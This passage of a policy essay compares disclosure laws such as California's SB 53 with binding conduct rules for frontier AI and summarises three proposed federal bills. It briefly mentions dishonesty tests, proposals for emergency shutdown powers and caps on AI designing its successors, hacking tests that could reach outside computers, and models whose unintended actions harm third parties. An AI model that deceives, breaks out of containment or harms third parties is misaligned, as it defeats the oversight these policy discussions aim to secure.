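Supporters of SB 53's approach think legislators know too little to write detailed safety rules for AI. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it was poorly suited to the pace of technological change. Writing a fixed number into law can go wrong. If a legislature had copied xAI's limit on dishonesty in 2025, for example, every developer might now have to pass a loose test that has little to do with catastrophe.

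The opposing view is that only rules about conduct will change what companies do, because a company will comply with a disclosure law by describing whatever it was going to do anyway. Newsom's experts moved much closer to this view after the break-ins. Besides baseline standards, they want the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

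Disclosure can change what a developer does even without a binding rule, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But the best evidence for disclosure comes from industries that already had enforceable standards, and the promises that frontier developers have weakened or withdrawn were mostly the expensive ones, where a binding rule would make the most difference.

Legislators don't have to make the same choice between disclosure and fixed rules for every risk. Nobody knows what score on a biological weapons test should block a release in 2028, so flexible disclosure makes sense there. A rule that developers must monitor hacking tests and seal them off from other people's computers would go out of date much more slowly. Legislators could write that rule now and leave the danger thresholds to disclosure until they know more.

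Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

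The FRONTIER Act's sponsors originally designed it to replace differing state laws with a single national standard, according to the National Law Review, but none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws. California and Illinois could therefore keep their own rules and add to them. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
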